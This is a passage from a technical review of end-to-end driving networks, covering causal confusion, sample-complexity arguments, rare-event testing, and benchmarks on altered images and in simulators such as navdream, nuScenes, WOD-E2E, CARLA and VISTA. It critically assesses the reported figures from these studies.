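De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five standard control tasks: a car on a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games. They gave some networks the previous action as an extra input, which in the Atari games appeared as a small symbol on the screen. These networks needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the networks without it, or never did. In Pong, the network with the symbol predicted the expert's held-out moves better than the other network but played worse.

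For driving they relied on figures that Dequan Wang and colleagues had obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V:

| | With the car's past positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 ± 1.8 | 1.3 ± 0.8 |
| Collisions | 6.5 ± 5.7 | 3.4 ± 2.6 |

The network with the history predicted better but drove about half as far. The collision counts vary so much that their ratio is only a rough guide, and the experiment was not designed to isolate the cause. Still, causal confusion would produce this pattern of better prediction and worse driving.

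De Haan and colleagues also proposed a fix. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs switched off, then searched for the best subset to keep, either by letting the network act or by querying the expert. In the two simplest tasks, tens of trial runs recovered most of the lost performance. In Pong, the method kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the symbol. However, it needs inputs that separate cleanly into factors, and they had not tried it on realistic driving.

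Later work has narrowed the problem but not solved it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses networks that repeat their previous action. In a closely related failure, a car stays stopped because its network learned to base its actions on the car's speed. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of the problem has so far required either its own fix or DAgger, which is general but resource-intensive, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another.

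That paper also notes a dispute over whether causal confusion is just covariate shift caused by feedback. The brake light example suggests that the two descriptions are compatible. The recordings contain almost no frames in which the car should be braking and the brake light is off, so training on them does not correct the network's false rule. More drives of the same kind would not help, but DAgger would, because it collects frames from drives in which the network itself fails to brake.

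Open-loop tests can miss the fault. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that confused networks have a low error on recordings but perform poorly once they act. A false link that held everywhere in the training data can also fail in a new place. If every school in the recordings had a yellow bus outside, the network may have learned to slow down for the bus rather than the children, and nobody would notice until it drove in a country without yellow buses.

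### Whether separate modules need fewer examples

The case for modules rests on an argument from Mobileye about sample complexity, the number of training examples a method needs to reach a given accuracy. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) considers systems that must be extremely accurate, such as self-driving cars. It compares end-to-end training with semantic abstraction, in which each module learns from its own labels, and demonstrates cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples.

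A made-up case, simpler than the paper's, shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose the right action depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the light is red and whether somebody is on the crossing. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations. A learner trained only on the final action, and which treats each combination as a new case, needs examples of all of them, including the very rare ones. Ten separate detectors, one for each fact, need only 20 kinds of example, because each detector needs examples of its fact being true and being false. Engineers write the rule that combines the detectors' answers. With twenty facts, there are about a million combinations, but the detectors need only 40 kinds of example.

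The result depends heavily on the assumptions that engineers know which facts matter, label them, and write the correct rule, and that the end-to-end learner cannot apply what it learned from one combination to the next. Real networks can do this to some extent. Shalev-Shwartz concedes that end-to-end training has the advantage of needing no labels for the parts, and claims the exponential gap only for some situations. The conclusion also suited Mobileye, which Shashua co-founded and which sold modular systems, just as the opposite conclusion suits Tesla and Wayve. This doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, but it may have influenced the choice of cases to analyze.

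Later theory shows that learning only the end result can also take fewer examples than learning the step that produces it. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) studies models that apply one learned step repeatedly, as language models do when they reason. It constructs steps that are arbitrarily hard to learn but whose result after two applications is always the same. Learning that result therefore takes no examples, even though learning the step takes many. As a loose parallel in driving, a detector may need thousands of labelled images to tell a fridge from a washing machine, but a network that only has to brake for both does not need to learn the difference.

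*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) finds a smaller gap in the same kind of model. The number of examples needed does not grow with the number of steps when every intermediate step is supervised. When only the final answer is supervised, the number grows at most linearly, and for some problems linear growth does occur. Neither paper is about driving, and their constructions are as artificial as Mobileye's. Together they make it hard to claim that either design needs fewer examples in general.

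The argument also applies less directly to some newer networks than to those like PilotNet. UniAD and TransFuser have auxiliary outputs that provide much of the supervision Shalev-Shwartz wanted modules to have, but they still lack a hand-written rule that covers combinations missing from the data.

### Rare events that testing may not exhaust

A practical developer might reply that none of this matters if the company keeps driving, finds the failures and fixes them. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that this method might never be enough. It depends on whether the danger comes from a few kinds of surprise or from a great many kinds that are each extremely rare, which statisticians call a heavy tail. In slides for a NASA workshop that October, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds after a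 billion miles of testing:

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Some surprise occurs once in | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
| Kinds met in a billion test miles | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing those | Very long, if every fix works | 1.01 million miles |

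How much testing helps depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. If a car starts out meeting one surprise per million miles and there are only a few kinds, a billion miles of testing more or less solves the problem. If there are 100,000 equally common kinds, the company fixes about a thousand of them over the same distance, and the car meets only 1% fewer surprises. Even after 100 billion miles, if surprises arrive at random, about 37% of the kinds would still not have appeared, and the car would meet a surprise every 2.7 million miles.

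The pessimistic case assumes that each fix resolves only the surprise that prompted it. If training on a mattress in the road also improves how the network handles sofas and ladders, the number of remaining surprises falls much faster. Developers of large networks are counting on this. Koopman agreed that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations would help. But retraining an end-to-end network can change its behaviour in scenes it used to handle well, so a fix may also add surprises.

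Nobody knows whether rare road scenes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, and Koopman's own slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman puts more hope in remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere helps a car in difficulty. If the car has to ask for that help, it must first recognise that it can't handle the scene.

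### What theory cannot say about one trained network

The worst-case theorems are about families of problems, and a particular network on a particular road may do far better than the worst case. The bounds are also too loose to predict much about real networks. If each of PilotNet's 250,000 or so parameters is stored in 16 bits, there are $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ possible PilotNets, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 2.8 million. Even if the theorem of Foster and colleagues applied to PilotNet despite its continuous output, it would take some 22 million recorded drives before the bound fell below $R$, the worst possible loss. A network with 10 billion parameters would need 40,000 times as many. Networks evidently learn to drive from far fewer drives, so counting parameters must badly overstate how many they need. As Foster and colleagues say, finding a measure that avoids this overstatement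 is an open problem.

The error rate $\varepsilon$ has to be measured, and small rates take many cases to measure. To be 95% confident that a network errs in fewer than one in 100,000 cases, a tester needs about 300,000 independent cases without an error. Neighbouring video frames don't count as independent because they are nearly identical. A large fleet can collect enough independent cases of ordinary motorway driving, but nobody has that many separate recordings of a rare scene such as a school bus unloading in a snowstorm.

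An error rate is defined over a specific set of scenes, but "unfamiliar scenes" is too broad to specify one because it includes everything missing from the training data. Testers have to choose which fog, obstacles and cities to include, and the same network can look safe or dangerous depending on their choice.

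## Tests on recorded and altered images

The easiest way to test a driving network on an unfamiliar scene is to alter a recorded image. A tester can add fog to thousands of photographs in an afternoon, without putting anyone at risk, and compare the network's output before and after. These tests are open-loop, so they measure only changes in the output.

### Testing without a correct answer

When a tester adds fog to an image, there is no human steering command for the foggy version. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem with metamorphic testing, a software engineering method that checks whether a program's outputs relate to each other as they should. *DeepRoad* (2018), a follow-up, illustrates the method with the sine function. A tester may not know $\sin(x)$ for some $x$, but $\sin(-x)$ must equal $-\sin(x)$, so a program that breaks this rule has a bug. For driving,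 the rule is that adding fog or rain to an image, or darkening it slightly, should leave the steering angle roughly unchanged.

"Roughly" needs a number. Let $\hat\theta_i$ be the human's steering angle for the original image and $\theta_{ti}$ the network's angle for the altered one. DeepTest reports an error when

$$(\hat\theta_i-\theta_{ti})^2>\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}},$$

where $\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images. With $\lambda=5$, the steering has to be wrong by more than $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ times the network's typical error.

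Tian and colleagues tested three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a steering competition run by Udacity, an online school. With $\lambda=5$, they counted 6,339 errors, including 4,448 in fog and 741 in rain. The rest came from simpler changes, such as brightness and blur, and from combinations of changes chosen to activate as many of the network's units as possible. They reviewed the errors and judged 130 to be false alarms.

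The totals depend heavily on $\lambda$. Rain produced 6,133 errors at $\lambda=1$ and 63 at $\lambda=10$. The differences between networks are more informative. Rambo, the second-placed network, made 4,112 of the fog errors and only 27 of the rain errors, while Chauffeur, in third place, made 201 fog errors and 650 rain errors. A network's performance in one kind of bad weather was therefore a poor guide to its performance in another.

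Retraining the third network on some of the altered images cut its error in fog from 0.18 to 0.10. But the fog in the new test came from the same filter, applied to the same recording, so this is weak evidence about real fog. The fog and rain were Photoshop effects. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, a 2018 survey, reports the objection that such filters cannot simulate complex weather. *DeepRoad* used images from a generative network instead.

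### Redrawing real scenes in ten styles

Image generators have improved enormously since then. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, used one called Flux to build a benchmark named navdream. They started from 2,304 real scenes in NAVSIM, a collection of recorded city driving that leaves out easy stretches in which the car stands still or holds a constant speed. Flux redrew the views from three forward cameras in ten styles:

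- heavy rain, heavy snow and light dust
- dawn, dusk and dappled light
- a vintage photograph and a toy-like computer game
- motion blur and digital noise

This produced 69,120 images. The road, the traffic and the human driver's path are the same in every style, so a change in a planner's score should come from appearance alone. Ordinary recordings of rain rarely allow this comparison because they usually come from different streets than recordings of sunshine.

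A planner in this test outputs a path for the next four seconds, and the NAVSIM software computes what would happen if the car followed it. The version of the score that Wang and colleagues used, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, has the form

$$\text{score}=\prod_{m\in\text{penalties}}S_m\;\times\;\frac{\sum_{m\in\text{averages}}w_mS_m}{\sum_{m\in\text{averages}}w_m}.$$

The penalties cover collisions that are the car's fault, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and running a red light. The weighted average covers time to collision, progress along the route, lane keeping and two measures of comfort. Because the average is multiplied by each penalty, a plan that scores zero on any penalty scores zero overall. The software ignores a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene.

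Wang and colleagues tested three planners with different planning heads. LTF, a camera-only relative of TransFuser, regresses a single path. DiffusionDrive refines noisy paths, and GTRS-Dense scores a large fixed set of candidate paths. Each planner had three versions. The standard version trained on ordinary NAVSIM images, and the second also trained on five of the redrawn styles. The third trained without redrawn images and used frozen features from DINOv3, a large vision model made by Meta. Scores below for redrawn images cover only the other five styles, which no planner had trained on.

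| Planner | Standard | Trained on varied styles | Frozen DINOv3 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 → 76.0 (−10.1%) | 85.2 → 81.9 (−3.8%) | 85.7 → 84.8 (−1.0%) |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 → 80.4 (−7.9%) | 86.6 → 82.0 (−5.3%) | 87.3 → 86.7 (−0.7%) |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 → 82.9 (−5.8%) | 87.9 → 85.2 (−3.1%) | 87.8 → 87.2 (−0.7%) |

Even LTF kept nine-tenths of its average score, so "catastrophic performance collapse", the paper's description of the falls in the first column, is too strong for that measure. The individual penalties look worse. LTF's score for staying on the drivable area fell from 92.4 to 87.5, which increased its shortfall from 100 by about two-thirds. The shortfall on at-fault collisions more than doubled for both LTF, from 2.2 points to 5.3, and GTRS-Dense, from 1.0 to 2.3. These planners were already far from roadworthy on the original images, and the change in appearance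 made them clearly worse.

### Why freezing the features helped

DINOv3 was trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, which very probably included snow, dusk and old photographs. Its training rewards similar features for differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same picture, which directly favours features that don't depend on colour or lighting. Image styles that are out-of-distribution for the planner may therefore be quite ordinary for DINOv3, which supplies the planner's features.

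The benefit in the table might come from the DINOv3 model's size rather than from freezing it. That model has about 840 million parameters, whereas the image network in the standard LTF and DiffusionDrive has about 21 million. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a smaller DINOv3 model inside LTF. They trained it once with the vision model frozen and once with fine-tuning, which lets training change the vision model too. Both versions scored 86.4 on the original images. On the redrawn ones, the frozen version scored 84.5 and the fine-tuned version 79.9. With the same architecture and starting features, fine-tuning more than tripled the drop, from 2.2% to 7.5%.

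The likely reason is that fine-tuning changes any feature if the change reduces the planning error on the training images. If a certain shade of grey nearly always means asphalt in those images, a feature that responds to the shade works as well as one that recognises road surfaces in general, and perhaps slightly better. The training loss does not penalise the network for losing its ability to recognise a road in orange light, because hardly any training images show one. With a frozen vision model, the planner can still learn to rely on the wrong feature, but training cannot change the features themselves.

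Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that fine-tuning makes the model specialise in textures and quirks of the data set. Their experiment measures the drop in performance but doesn't identify which textures caused it. On NAVSIM's ordinary test set, the fine-tuned version scored only slightly higher than the frozen one (86.8 against 86.4), but a developer who looked only at that test would have chosen the fine-tuned version, which was less robust.

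Frozen features helped much less when the situation itself was difficult. NAVSIM has a harder test set, whose first stage consists of 244 real scenes. The standard LTF scored 68.9 on these scenes, compared with 84.7 on the ordinary set, and with frozen features it scored only 70.6. Difficult scenes thus lowered LTF's score more than redrawing did. All of these figures are for four-second plans. Other researchers have tried frozen features in simulated driving, where errors can compound.

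### Redrawn weather and real weather

The frozen versions kept 99% of their scores, which they could hardly have done if Flux had often erased kerbs or moved cars. The redrawn images must therefore still contain nearly everything needed to plan the original path. This supports the claim that the standard planners failed because of how they processed the images.

Real bad weather differs from redrawn weather because it removes information. Snow buries lane markings and kerbs, spray hides the car in front, and slush covers the lens. A planner can do very well on redrawn snow, where the edge of the road is still faintly visible, but fail to locate the road in a real snowstorm.

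Real snow also changes the correct action. A careful driver slows down, leaves a longer gap and follows the ruts. The navdream test doesn't simulate slippery roads. Its recorded traffic moves as it did in the original weather, and its score still rewards progress, so a planner that sensibly slowed down could lose points. The progress score of GTRS-Dense fell from 81.8 to 75.9 on redrawn images, and some of that drop may reflect caution that a passenger would welcome.

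Several of the styles, such as the vintage photograph, do not represent road conditions. A large drop in a planner's score on navdream is good evidence that the planner depends on superficial appearance, but a small drop shows only that it can handle changes in appearance, which is one of the easier parts of driving in bad weather.

### Recordings from other cities

Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, tried to prepare planners for a move to another city with an extra module that is active only in training. The module stores a set of typical human paths, sorted into groups such as left turns, and learns for each path a list of numbers that represents the kind of scene it belongs to. For a new scene, it picks a group $c$ and predicts a path with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates unknown values from similar known cases:

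$$\hat p=\bar w_c+\kappa(e,B_c)\,\kappa(B_c)^{-1}\,\tilde W_c.$$

$e$ represents the new scene, $B_c$ the stored scenes in the group, $\bar w_c$ the group's average path, and $\tilde W_c$ each stored path's difference from that average. The function $\kappa$ measures similarity and approaches zero for scenes with little in common. The main planner is trained to match both this prediction and the human's path. After training, the planner drives without the module, so the module adds no computation in the car.

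When the new scene resembles none of the stored ones, $\kappa(e,B_c)$ is close to zero, so the method no longer helps and the prediction is just the group's average path. An average left turn is a reasonable first guess at an unfamiliar junction in a new city, but a bad one if an object such as a mattress is in the way.

Yasarla and colleagues report that RoCA made planners more robust across cities and on degraded images. When they then trained a planner on data from a new city, RoCA did significantly better than ordinary fine-tuning. RoCA can also select the most useful scenes for that training with an uncertainty estimate, which might also serve as a warning signal. But how closely a planner matches recorded paths is an uncertain measure of how well it drives.

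### Prediction error is a poor guide to driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator and saved each at several points in its training. They then compared each saved network's steering error on recorded drives with its success in driving to a destination. The test used a town and weather that were absent from the training data.

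Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between mean squared steering error and success rate had a magnitude of 0.39, which means steering error accounted for only about 15% of the variation in success. Two of the networks had the same error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips there and the other 56%.

Another pair of networks suggests why. Both often deviated from the expert's steering, and their average errors were similar. One made a large error in the middle of a turn, which barely affected its average. But mistakes of this kind made it crash in every trial, while the other network completed most trips.

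Adding images from two side cameras, angled 30 degrees to the left and right, helped more than changing the formula. It raised the correlation to 0.77, while the best formula with the front camera alone reached 0.65. The side cameras show roughly what the front camera would see if the car were pointing the wrong way, so the test includes some of the states that a car reaches through its own errors.

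That formula worked less well in harder conditions. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the comparison with 82 variants of TransFuser on longer CARLA routes with more complicated traffic, using a driving score that accounts for collisions and other infractions. The formula's correlation with this score was 0.22. The best existing measure, the distance between the last points of the planned and recorded paths, reached about 0.61. A new measure, which gives more weight to errors in scenes where the network is uncertain, reached 0.69. Both studies took place mainly in simulation, with small research networks, so the exact figures may not apply to a production car.

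### Planners that hardly use their cameras

For several years, researchers compared end-to-end planners mainly on nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore. They usually measured the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, and how often the planned path collided with recorded traffic. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presents a small planner that received the car's past path, its speed and similar data, but no camera images or lidar. It performed about as well as planners that used camera images or lidar, and its average distance error was about 20% lower.

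A planner can score well without camera images because most of the recorded driving is uneventful. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that the car drives straight in 73.9% of nuScenes. They removed the past path from the blind planner's inputs, since it came from the human driver and might reveal the path the planner had to predict. This left only the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, plus a command such as "turn left". The planner's average error was still 0.35 metres, compared with 0.46 for a version of UniAD that also received the car's speed.

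Li and colleagues then altered the inputs of VAD, another well-known planner:

| Input to VAD | Average distance from human path | Collision rate | Map accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 47.0 |
| Snow added to images | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 29.4 |
| Fog added to images | 0.45 m | 0.30% | 29.4 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 0.0 |
| Reported speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 47.0 |

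When given blank images, VAD detected nothing, yet its planned path moved only nine centimetres further from the human driver's. Halving the reported speed while leaving the images intact had a far larger effect. Causal confusion predicts both results.

The result makes every test on altered images harder to interpret. If adding snow lowers a planner's score only slightly, the planner may be recognising the road through the snow, or it may not have been using the images. VAD would pass a test that added fog to nuScenes, even though it would be a very poor choice for driving in fog. Testers can tell the two cases apart by also blanking the images and checking whether the score falls sharply.

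For navdream, the second explanation is less likely. NAVSIM excludes driving at a constant speed, and the planners with frozen features stayed on the drivable area in at least 93% of the redrawn scenes, which would be difficult without using the cameras. Testing the planners on blank images would provide stronger evidence.

### What newer benchmarks changed

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that open-loop tests are still useful because they are efficient and the main problem is the choice of test data and metrics. Newer benchmarks use different data and metrics.

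Li and colleagues added a measure of how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road. On this measure, the blind planner did worse than UniAD, at 2.93% against 1.59%. The step in UniAD that moves a finished path away from other traffic reduced the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%, but raised the rate of crossing the road's edge from 1.72% to 7.83%.

NAVSIM combines such checks in one score and leaves out the easiest scenes, but it is still not a dependable substitute for driving. Aich and colleagues found that its original score tracked performance less well in CARLA than on the data it was designed for, probably because the score assumes that other traffic doesn't react to the car.

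After a planner makes its first plan, the second version of NAVSIM tests it again on images rendered from positions that the car might have reached, with traffic that responds. The standard LTF scored 68.9 on the real scenes in the first stage and 37.6 on the 4,164 synthetic scenes. Some of the difference may come from the rendering, but a planner would also be expected to score lower when it has to continue from places where the human driver never was.

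Waymo changed both the scenes and the method for judging plans. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 twenty-second recordings of situations such as a scooter falling into the road, a flock of birds or a cyclist losing control. To check how rare these situations are, the team ran its automatic search on 6.4 million miles of driving. The search selected 0.1% of the distance, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the total.

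Waymo asked trained raters to judge three possible five-second paths in each scene, because no single path is clearly the correct response to something like a flock of birds, and predicting collisions requires knowing where each bird will go. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses two for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when several faults occur together. At least one of the three paths has to be a good response.

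A planner's score depends on how close its path comes to the rated ones after three and five seconds. At speeds above 11 metres per second, a plan matches a rated path at the three-second mark if it is within one metre sideways and four metres lengthwise, and it then gets that path's rating $s$. Outside this box it gets

$$s\times0.1^{\,d-1},$$

where $d$ is the larger of the two errors, each divided by its limit. If the plan is 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10, it gets $10\times0.1^{0.2}\approx6.3$. The software takes the best result among the three paths, averages the two time points and raises anything below 4 to 4. A planner that turns right when every rated path turns left therefore still gets 4, and so does one that finds a good solution the raters were not shown.

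The best entry in Waymo's October 2025 paper, a vision-language model called Poutine, scored an average of 7.986. A lightweight network without a language model scored 7.543. This gap is fairly small on a scale that starts at 4, and part of it may exist because Poutine's reinforcement learning used the rating score as its reward. The raters' minimum for a safe and feasible path is 6, but an average near 8 doesn't show how many individual plans scored below that.

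Distance from the human path was again an unreliable measure. Across 19 entries, it was only mildly related to the rating score, and one of the entries with the smallest distance errors had one of the lowest ratings.

Situations that are rare on the road were also not necessarily new to these networks. Half of the recordings (2,037) form a training set selected in the same way as the test set, so entrants could train their networks on other examples of falling objects and erratic cyclists. The test set does include some cities missing from the training set. The test remains open-loop because realistic simulation of the cameras would have required too much computing.

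## Simulated driving in new weather, light and places

Simulator tests are closed-loop, so they can show whether a network stays on an unfamiliar road, recovers from its own errors or crashes. Researchers have mainly used two simulators to change the weather, light and place. The simulators produce images in different ways, which affects what each can test.

### How CARLA and VISTA produce what the car sees

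CARLA draws its world with Unreal Engine 4, a video game engine. Artists modelled 40 buildings, 16 vehicles and 50 pedestrians and laid out two small towns, with 2.9 km and 1.4 km of road (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017, *CARLA*). At each step the network sends steering, throttle and brake commands, and the engine moves the car and renders the view from its new position. Researchers can adjust the sun, clouds, fog, rain and puddles without changing the street.

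VISTA, from MIT, works from real video. Amini, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *VISTA 2.0*, give the steps:

1. Calculate where the latest steering command takes the car.
2. Find the recorded frame from the nearest position.
3. Place the contents of that frame in three-dimensional space.
4. Project them back into an image from the car's new position.

PilotNet's simulator was similar to VISTA but treated the ground as flat. VISTA's snow and darkness are real because they were recorded on drives in those conditions. But the car can't stray far from the recorded path (the MIT team counted being two metres off it as a crash). Snowy and dry scenes also come from different drives, so a researcher can't change only the weather, as they can in CARLA.

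### New towns and new weather in CARLA

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained three systems in the larger town under four kinds of weather. One was a modular system, one a network that imitated about 14 hours of human driving, and one a network that learned by reinforcement for the equivalent of 12 days. On the hardest task, the car had to reach a destination through traffic. These are the percentages of trips completed:

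| System | Training town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 77 | 89 | 24 | 44 |
| Imitation | 83 | 82 | 38 | 42 |
| Reinforcement | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The imitation network succeeded less than half as often in a new town, but new weather made almost no difference. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which covered four kinds of weather but only one town. The new weather conditions, a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset, were also mild. The modular system did no better in the new town, because its perception module had learned from images of the old one.

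A trip counted as a success even if the car hit something on the way. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, introduced a stricter test called NoCrash, in which any substantial collision ends the trip. Their best network learned from 10 hours of driving by an automated expert, and completed these percentages of trips:

| Traffic | Training town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
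|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 96 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 83 | 77 | 49 | 56 |
| Dense | 42 | 47 | 23 | 24 |

Dense traffic in the familiar town worsened driving more than an unfamiliar town without traffic did. The empty new town was much harder in familiar weather than in new weather, as earlier CARLA studies had also found. The combined effect of two changes is therefore not simply the sum of their separate effects, even where researchers can change one thing at a time.

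### The car that would not start again

A car waiting at a red light is nearly always still waiting a tenth of a second later, so in the training data a speed of zero almost always goes with no throttle. A network that receives the car's speed as input can therefore learn to stay still because it is already still. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem, a case of causal confusion. They attributed a failure to it when the car made no attempt to move for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out.

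Training on more data made the network drive worse in the new town and weather. With no traffic there, a network trained on 10 hours of driving completed 91% of its trips and ran out of time on 4%. With 100 hours, it completed 55% and ran out of time on 42%. All 100 hours came from the same town, so the extra data contained many more waiting cars but no new streets. With the extra data, the share of red lights the network drove through fell from 47% to 27% in the training town but rose from 64% to 78% in the new town and weather.

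As a partial remedy, the team made the network also estimate the car's speed from the image. This encourages it to use visual cues for moving or stopping, such as free space or a green light. In the empty new town and weather, the success rate was 90% with this extra output and 66% without it. Even with it, some cars still failed to start again after stopping.

Codevilla and colleagues also trained the same network 12 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. They estimate that success in dense traffic can vary by up to 42% between runs, or 38% if the image layers start from weights trained on ordinary photographs. In one comparison of two runs, one network tended to run into the car in front, while the other often stopped for no reason. A difference of a few points between two networks, each trained once, is therefore weak evidence that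 one design is better.

New towns are still difficult for recent networks. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) trained a descendant of TransFuser that scored 95 out of 100 on short routes in towns it had trained in. On 20 routes in Town13, averaging 12.4 km, it scored 14.65 when its training data included that town and 4.04 when it did not. A privileged planner scored 58.5 on these routes, so they are hard, but much better driving is possible. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tested three methods that used reinforcement learning on images. After training in one CARLA town, they completed on average between 5.8% and 14.3% of trips in four others.

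### Five factors, with up to three changed at once

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, used VISTA to find out which changes matter most. They described each scene by five factors: place (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They trained most of their networks on dry rural roads in summer daylight, with cars as the other road users. They then counted how many factors in each test differed from training, so snow in winter counts as two changes.

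| Network | Mean success in unfamiliar conditions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.4% | about 7 ms |
| Vision transformer, one frame | 57.2% | 17 ms |
| Vision transformer, 16 frames | 49.2% | 17 ms |
| Frozen DINO features | 84.0% | about 40 ms |
| Frozen CLIP features | 86.4% | about 67 ms |
| Frozen BLIP-2 features | 88.5% | 2,355 ms |

A vision transformer splits the image into patches and relates each patch to the others. DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 are large models trained on general images, with CLIP and BLIP-2 also trained on text. Using their frozen features helped far more than the choice between a convolutional network and a transformer. This agrees with the navdream results on redrawn images, and in these tests the networks' steering also affected what happened next.

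The best network takes about 2.4 seconds per decision. The simulator can pause during that time, but on a real road a car at 50 km/h would travel 33 metres. *See Less, Drive Better* (Mallak, Aasi and colleagues, 2026) made a similar network 2.4 times faster by using a random half of the patches in each frame, and its success also rose by about six points. It still needed more than a second per decision. The CLIP version scores only two points lower than the BLIP-2 version and is about 35 times faster, so it looks much more practical.

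The test drives were also short, lasting at most 200 steps at 30 frames per second, or less than seven seconds. On dry urban streets by day, the BLIP-2 network scored 60.6%. If that is the share of drives it completed, and failures are independent, it would drive for a full minute without failing about 1% of the time.

### Which changes hurt most

Averaged over the networks, changing from rural to urban roads reduced success by 31%, as did changing from day to night. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by about 10%, and moderate rain by about 7%. The effect of changing seasons varied more, with a drop of about 10% from summer to autumn and 85% from autumn to spring.

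Networks differed in whether urban roads or darkness hurt them more, although the averages for the two conditions are equal. The BLIP-2 network lost 39 points on urban roads and only 8 at night. The convolutional network that Mallak and colleagues tested, which had no pretrained features, did worse at night, scoring 30% on rural roads at night and 55% on urban roads by day. Frozen features therefore seem to help a great deal with darkness and less with a new kind of road.

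The 7% for rain is hard to compare with the other averages. Mallak and Maalouf list rain only on urban streets in summer, so rain is never the only change for a network trained on rural roads. The figure probably comes from one network, which used BLIP-2 features, had also trained on dry urban streets, and scored 93.1% in urban rain. The study's weaker networks might have lost far more.

They also recommend training on snowy winter roads if only one factor is likely to change, because a network trained there still scored 98% after one change. But the only listed condition that differs from their snowy winter scene in one factor has animals instead of cars, so the 98% gives no reason to expect that the network could handle a change of light or place.

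### Why the effects did not add up

The BLIP-2 network averaged 89.0% after one change, 87.6% after two and 89.8% after three. Mallak and Maalouf take the rise at three changes as a sign that some changes partly cancel each other. A simpler explanation is that the averages cover different scenes. The hardest setting, a dry urban street by day, appears among the scenes with one and two changes but not among those with three. Without it, the averages fall with each added change, from about 96% to 92% to 90%.

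Some results do look like cancellation. The same network scored 60.6% on urban streets by day and 84.8% at night. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes edges easier to see. However, rain by day also raised the score, to 80.7%, which street lighting cannot explain. The dry daytime recordings may contain harder streets or harsher shadows. According to Mallak and colleagues, VISTA draws on about two hours of real driving, an average of about 15 minutes for each of eight combinations of place, season, weather and light, so one awkward junction could noticeably lower the score for "urban".

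Arithmetic also limits the combined loss. The convolutional network without pretrained features lost 70 points at night and 45 on urban roads. On urban roads at night it lost 55 points, and it could not have lost the full 115.

Other combinations of changes appeared to reduce performance more than the separate changes did. Going from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced performance by 81%. This figure must come from a network trained on spring scenes, and the only such network described learned from five recorded drives without pretrained features. Comparing its result on summer nights with averages from stronger networks cannot show that the two changes amplify each other.

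### Why several frames did not help

The transformer with 16 frames, about a second of video, did worse than the one with a single frame, although the extra frames could in principle show how fast other cars are moving. Even in the training conditions, it scored 61% and the single-frame version scored 100%, so unfamiliar scenes cannot fully explain the gap. Mallak and Maalouf say that the frames need better alignment and a way of combining them that takes motion into account.

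Causal confusion may also have contributed, because successive frames reveal how the car is already turning. Amini and colleagues found this problem in networks that used event cameras, which record only changes in brightness. The networks could infer the steering from the car's motion without using information about the road. The team then inserted arbitrary steering commands into the training drives, so that the car's motion no longer revealed the correct steering. On a real test track, the average number of interventions fell from 18.0 to 6.5. Mallak and Maalouf did not try this with their networks.

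### What more data and more varied data bought

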